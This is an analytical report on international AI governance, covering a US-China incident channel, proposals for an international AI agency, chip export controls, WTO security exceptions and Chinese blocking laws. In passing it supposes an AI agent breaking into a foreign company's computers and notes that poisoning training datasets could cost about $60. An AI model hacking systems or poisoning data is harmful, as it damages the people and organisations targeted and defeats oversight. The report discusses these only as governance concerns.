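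Neither the incident channel nor the commitment on military decisions includes any verification. The channel might still provide some information that each side could check. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's computers, the company might detect the attack, and Beijing could see whether Washington reported it and how accurately. Repeated honest reports would build some trust. But this check only works for incidents that reach the other country, and a dangerous failure inside an American or Chinese laboratory would leave no trace abroad.

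The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Without a definition, either government could stay silent and claim that nothing reportable had happened.

The dispute over chips has complicated even this limited cooperation. Washington announced its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought the two sides might prefer to begin with farm trade, where they could show results more easily than on AI or semiconductors. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

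### Who has endorsed an international agency

The idea of an international AI agency has had more support from company leaders and UN officials than from the governments that would have to admit its inspectors. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an authority like the IAEA that could inspect and require audits of AI systems above a certain level of capability or computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he would favour such an agency but that only member states could create it.

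The UN Secretary-General's high-level advisory body on AI was more cautious than he was. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which resolution 79/325 later established. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, but it thought one with powers to monitor and verify might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

Two years later, Guterres asked countries to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. His request did not name an agency or include inspections. The United States has rejected a global regulator outright. China supports a larger role for the UN and has founded its own organisation, but has not endorsed an agency that could inspect Chinese laboratories.

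The IAEA's history gives supporters of an AI agency some encouragement. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty required most states to accept full safeguards, and it spent much of that time promoting civilian nuclear power. An AI agency could similarly begin with research and training and add inspectors later. But the IAEA grew out of an American proposal, and the United States could offer nuclear technology to states that accepted safeguards. China's new organisation lacks American support, and China has few advanced chips to spare. An American-backed agency could offer chips, but the United States already attaches its own conditions to them and may see no reason to share that power.

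### Why statements are weak evidence

Most of these statements have no consequences for the speaker. General Assembly votes don't oblige any state to admit inspectors, and a leader can ask for human control of AI without changing a single data centre. We can learn more from the exceptions. The United States slightly damaged its diplomatic standing by demanding a vote it was certain to lose, so its objection to UN oversight is probably sincere, at least under Trump. Biden's officials took a different position only two years earlier, and Trump's successor might too.

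Governments also address several audiences at once. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI. On the same day, according to the Chinese account, he spoke to Xi about cooperating on it. He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two leaders does not create a regulator. But an American technology company, a Malaysian minister and a Chinese diplomat could each rely on a different part of that day's remarks.

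The statements are also too vague to test. A government seriously considering inspection would have to decide who chose the sites, how much notice inspectors gave, whether they could copy records, who saw the results, and what it could keep closed for military reasons. In 1963 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on inspections for a nuclear test ban, but Washington had proposed seven and Moscow three, so each could work out what the other's offer would mean. None of the statements on AI described here contains a comparable figure.

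## Legal analysis: sovereignty, consent and the security exception

China's objections to the American chip rule of November 2026 correspond to recognisable legal arguments that any host state could make. Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion, long-arm jurisdiction and overstretching the concept of national security. Coercion matters in deciding whether a state has really consented to a regime. The objection to long-arm jurisdiction is that one country's law is being applied to conduct in another, and national security is the usual defence of a trade restriction.

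### Consent and dependence

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. If the United States and China adopted the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, Brazil would have no legal duty to register its chips until it joined.

A state may not send officials to exercise public authority on another state's territory without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The permission must come from the government, so a data centre's owner alone cannot authorise a foreign inspection. Switzerland makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorisation, and this can apply to a private person who gathers evidence for a foreign agency.

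Conditions on supply avoid both rules, at least in form. The November rule specifies which sales need a licence. It places no obligation on Malaysia, which remains free to keep American officials out and lose the chips. No official has to cross the border, because data centres give their customer records to the seller. International law generally lets a state refuse to trade unless it has promised otherwise. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion.

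Critics can reply that consent means little when a state depends heavily on the other party. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes "strong" AI sovereignty, where all the inputs are domestic, from "weak" sovereignty, where trusted allies control some of them. Many countries accepted the weak form by relying on Nvidia's chips or on Chinese open models. Frazier argues that the Diffusion Rule then made the United States a less reliable supplier. A country that built its data centres when chips came without conditions cannot easily refuse conditions added later.

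Existing law gives little support to the argument that economic pressure makes a treaty void, though it is a good political argument. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state obtained by threatening or using force. When governments negotiated the convention in the late 1960s, a group of developing countries wanted it to cover economic pressure too. They got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure, which does not make any treaty void.

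The rule against intervention offers a somewhat better basis. It forbids one state to coerce another on matters that the other may decide freely, such as its export policy. But in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice could not regard American measures that included an end to aid, a 90% cut in the quota for Nicaraguan sugar and a complete trade embargo as a breach of this rule. Refusing to sell chips is mild by comparison. BIS's warning that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion is closer to coercion, because it targets the government's own policy, though the court's view of the sugar quota weakens that argument.

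A regime can still be fragile if states consent to it reluctantly. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) argues that an effective international regime would need the endorsement of foreign governments and companies. It cites a French government commission that accused President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI of "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing development elsewhere. A government that holds this view may sign a binding agreement and still look for a way out of it.

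### What the Security Council could impose

The Security Council can create duties without a new treaty, because every UN member has agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. It must first determine that a threat to international peace exists. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, whether or not those states had joined the relevant treaties. A resolution on AI could require every state to register large groups of chips and control their resale.

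Resolution 1540 is a limited precedent because it created a committee to review national reports but no inspectorate. Some governments objected even to this arrangement because the 15 members of the Security Council were legislating for all other states.

The United States and China could agree on an inspection regime for all other states and pass it through the Security Council, provided that Russia, France and Britain did not veto it and the resolution got the nine votes it needs. Such a regime would meet the legal requirement of consent. It would also divide states into two classes, as India complained about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

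### Freedom to act in foreign networks

The law on territory is less settled when the intruder uses a network. Suppose an intelligence agency breaks into a foreign data centre's computers to find out what the centre is training, and damages nothing. Kurosaki (2026) explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that governments disagree about whether this violates the host state's sovereignty. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state does. Most Western governments would require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty yet applies in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

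Kurosaki attributes the British and American positions largely to their intelligence work, since a strict rule would make many quiet intrusions unlawful. But both governments now have AI systems to protect from the same kind of intrusion. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working normally. An attacker who corrupts training data may cause no visible harm for months or years, and researchers have shown that $60 would have been enough to poison parts of the datasets used to train major models. Neither attack clearly violates sovereignty under the British or American position. The victim could still impose sanctions or indict the hackers, but would have no clear right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use in response to a legal wrong.

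Kurosaki cites the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights as evidence that Washington considers weights a security asset. This evidence weakened when BIS rescinded those controls with the rest of the rule, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The order that blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a more recent sign of the same concern.

China and Russia advocate sovereignty over networks, but other governments accuse them of frequent intrusions. Kurosaki thinks the alleged intrusions do little to weaken the sovereignty rule, because a state that breaks into a network and denies it has not claimed a right to do so.

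If the strict view prevails, a supplier monitoring compute will need consent to check a foreign data centre over a network, much as it does for a visit. Signal-delay tests would be easier to defend if the chip's owner had agreed to them in the sales contract and a company ran the servers. Even then, the African Union statement that Kurosaki quotes leaves open whether the owner's consent is enough or the government must also consent.

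### Rules that follow the product and rules that follow the market

American export law covers goods from the United States wherever they go, foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and some goods that foreign factories make using American technology or equipment. The last category matters for AI because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A Singaporean company may therefore need American permission to sell a server to a Malaysian one, even if the server has never been in the United States.

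The EU's AI Act instead follows access to the market, so a foreign developer can avoid its duties by staying out of the Union.

The European approach rests on territory, the least controversial ground of jurisdiction, since every state regulates what companies sell within its borders. The American approach is harder to justify. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, but the Malaysian buyer is not American and a chip has no nationality. A state may also regulate foreign conduct that seriously affects it or threatens its security, though the limits of this power are disputed.

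In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the location or origin of goods gave the United States no authority over the foreigners who controlled them. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the ban. The United States lifted the ban within five months, after its allies had refused to cooperate.

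The best American defence is that *Lotus* left states wide freedom to make laws about conduct abroad and required consent only for enforcing them there. The United States can enforce its chip rules at home by refusing the next licence, fining companies that do business in America or blacklisting them. It can also argue that advanced chips in Chinese hands threaten its security. That argument is stronger for a cluster that serves the Chinese army than for one that serves an ordinary Chinese company, but the November rule covers both.

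A rule based on market access can also reach far abroad in practice. The Commission may want documents, code or weights that a developer keeps on servers in another country. China already objects to such European demands in cases unrelated to AI.

### A chip licence under trade law

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from restricting exports except through duties, taxes and charges. The ban explicitly covers export licences, although a licence that officials grant automatically, with no power to refuse it, is usually acceptable. The new licence requirement for Singapore is therefore hard to defend under Article XI alone. It also treats Singapore worse than Germany, although the GATT generally requires equal treatment of members. Renting computing power is a service, so it falls under a separate agreement, where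 a state's duties depend more on what it promised for that service.

The United States would rely on Article XXI, the security exception, as its defence. The article, as reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. The circumstances relevant to chips are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

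Governments disagree about who decides whether the circumstances required for the security exception exist. The first case to produce a ruling on this question was brought by Ukraine in 2016, after Russia restricted Ukraine's road and rail trade with several former Soviet republics. Russia argued that the WTO panel could not review its claim of a security interest, and the United States agreed. In April 2019 the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* ruled that it could review the claim, but also that Russia had met the conditions for the exception, according to Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019).

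The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency and whether Russia had acted during it. It then checked that Russia had invoked its security interests in good faith and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to the emergency. It left Russia to judge whether the restrictions were necessary. The Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel* notes that Russia described the emergency only vaguely, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war.

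The emergency requirement would probably be the hardest part of the test for a chip-licensing rule to meet. The 2019 panel said that heightened tension or latent armed conflict could qualify, but ordinary political and economic disputes could not. In 2022 another panel found that American concerns about Hong Kong were not grave enough to be an emergency in US-China relations. The United States could point to the risk of war over Taiwan, but China would answer that Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 and that the United States had approved sales of H200 chips. The United States could instead rely on the clause about military supply, which requires no emergency. It would then need to connect chips rented in Singapore to the Chinese armed forces, even though the rule covers Chinese companies in almost any business.

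The connection to security would be easier to show, because the Megaspeed case makes a fear of diversion plausible. Singapore could object that the rule exempts American-owned data centres on its territory, which looks like commercial favouritism. BIS could answer that it can punish American owners directly and that their suppliers must report every month. A panel that required only a plausible connection might well accept this answer.

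The United States still rejects any review of claims under the security exception. Shaw (2026), in testimony to Congress, reports that American reform proposals of December 2025 again called the exception self-judging. The United States then asked members to adopt an authoritative interpretation in *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). Under the proposal, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would decide for itself whether an action was necessary and whether the required circumstances existed, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. An authoritative interpretation needs the support of three quarters of the members. The proposed one would protect China's restrictions on metals and robots as much as American restrictions on chips.

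Even a clear ruling might not change much. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the ruling without binding force. The United States did this after the Hong Kong decision. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but the most that China or Singapore could expect from such a case is a public finding in its favour. Singapore would have to weigh the value of that finding against the possible effect of a complaint on its next licence application.

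### Blocking and secrecy laws

A blocking law forbids people to obey certain foreign laws. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on trade with Cuba and Iran. It prohibits European companies from complying with the listed American laws unless the Commission authorises it, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The list does not include American chip controls, so the statute does not stop a German data centre from complying with them. The statute has also given companies weak protection against the sanctions it does cover. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran because they had more to lose in the United States.

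China has built a wider set of laws, including a 2026 regulation known as Decree 835.

| Chinese law | What it covers | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-extraterritoriality rules, 2021 | Foreign limits on Chinese companies' normal business with third countries | An order in May against American sanctions on five oil refiners |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, 2021 | Discriminatory measures against Chinese people and organisations | Seven American organisations listed in August |
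| Data Security Law, 2021 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | None identified here |
| Decree 835, April 2026 | Foreign measures that Beijing finds to be improper extraterritorial jurisdiction | Orders in May and August against EU investigations |

China's commerce ministry issued the first order under the 2021 rules in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *China’s Counter-Sanctions Measures*. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that Chinese citizens and organisations must not recognise, enforce or comply with the American sanctions in question.

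Those rules fit the November chip rule closely. They apply when a foreign law improperly restricts Chinese companies' normal trade with companies in third countries, according to Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*. In remarks reported by Global Times, the commerce ministry used nearly the same words, accusing Washington of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation between Chinese enterprises and those of other countries". The similarity would make a blocking order easy to write, though it may be a coincidence.

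Decree 835 gives Beijing stronger powers. Officials consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. If they find the measure improper and announce this, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Beijing can freeze the assets of foreign companies that take part, restrict their trade with China and bar them from receiving Chinese data. Chinese companies can sue for their losses.

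Under the American rule, a Malaysian data-centre operator that has a subsidiary in Shenzhen and rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would need a licence to keep serving that customer after 17 February 2027. It would also have to tell its chip supplier who owns the customer or risk losing its supply of new chips.

If Beijing designated the American rule under Decree 835, dropping the customer would mean carrying out a forbidden measure. The customer could then sue in a Chinese court, and the authorities could freeze the Shenzhen subsidiary's assets. Giving the customer's ownership records to the American supplier might also count as helping to carry out the rule. The decree allows exemptions, but according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, only Chinese citizens and organisations may apply. The Shenzhen subsidiary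 could therefore apply, but its Malaysian parent apparently could not. An American licence would let the operator keep both its customer and its chip supply, but the operator would have to disclose the ownership records to get one.

This conflict was still hypothetical in early December 2026. On 30 November American agencies warned that companies might face penalties, lawsuits or asset seizures in China for obeying American export controls, according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026). The agencies have an interest in presenting China as a dangerous place to invest. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) reports that their advisory identifies only two uses of the decree, both against EU investigations. Beijing has a reason to hold back, because punishing foreign data centres would hurt the companies that rent chips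 to Chinese developers.

European demands for information may produce a conflict sooner. China's justice ministry forbade people to assist EU subsidy investigations of the security-scanner maker Nuctech in May 2026 and the online retailer JD.com in August. In the JD.com case, the ministry said the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information located in China", according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe*. If the Commission used its evaluation powers to ask a Chinese developer for weights stored in China, the ministry could issue the same kind of order. The developer would risk a European fine for withholding the weights and a Chinese penalty for handing them over.

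Decree 835 also weakens China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that the decree expressly affirms China's extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time. China limits the claim to acts with an "appropriate connection" to the country, but American officials would describe their chip rules similarly.

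### Security exclusions in AI agreements

Governments often avoid these disputes by leaving security out of an agreement. The AI Act exempts military and national security systems, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so an Act without this exemption would have faced political and legal opposition. The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, so a commercial model is still subject to the Act even if an army also uses it.

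The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks from private companies in some way. The convention excludes national defence. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. None of them had to decide which military systems an outsider might examine. The convention provides for reports and meetings between parties, but not for international inspectors.

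These exclusions resemble those the United States wrote for itself in chemical and nuclear inspection. They make agreements easier to sign, because a government can accept duties for civilian AI without opening its armed forces to inspection. They also make the agreements less useful to a state that mainly fears a rival's military.

The exclusions would weaken a rule on total computation more than they would weaken a test of a particular model. The site with 10,000 chips described earlier can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If its operator could withhold records for a fifth of that work by calling it military, inspectors could not account for 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is too little for a forbidden training run if the limit is 10²⁶, but enough for 26 runs of 10²⁴. A treaty with a high limit could therefore leave some military computing uninspected, while one with a low limit would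 need either access to military work or a way to verify it without revealing what it was.
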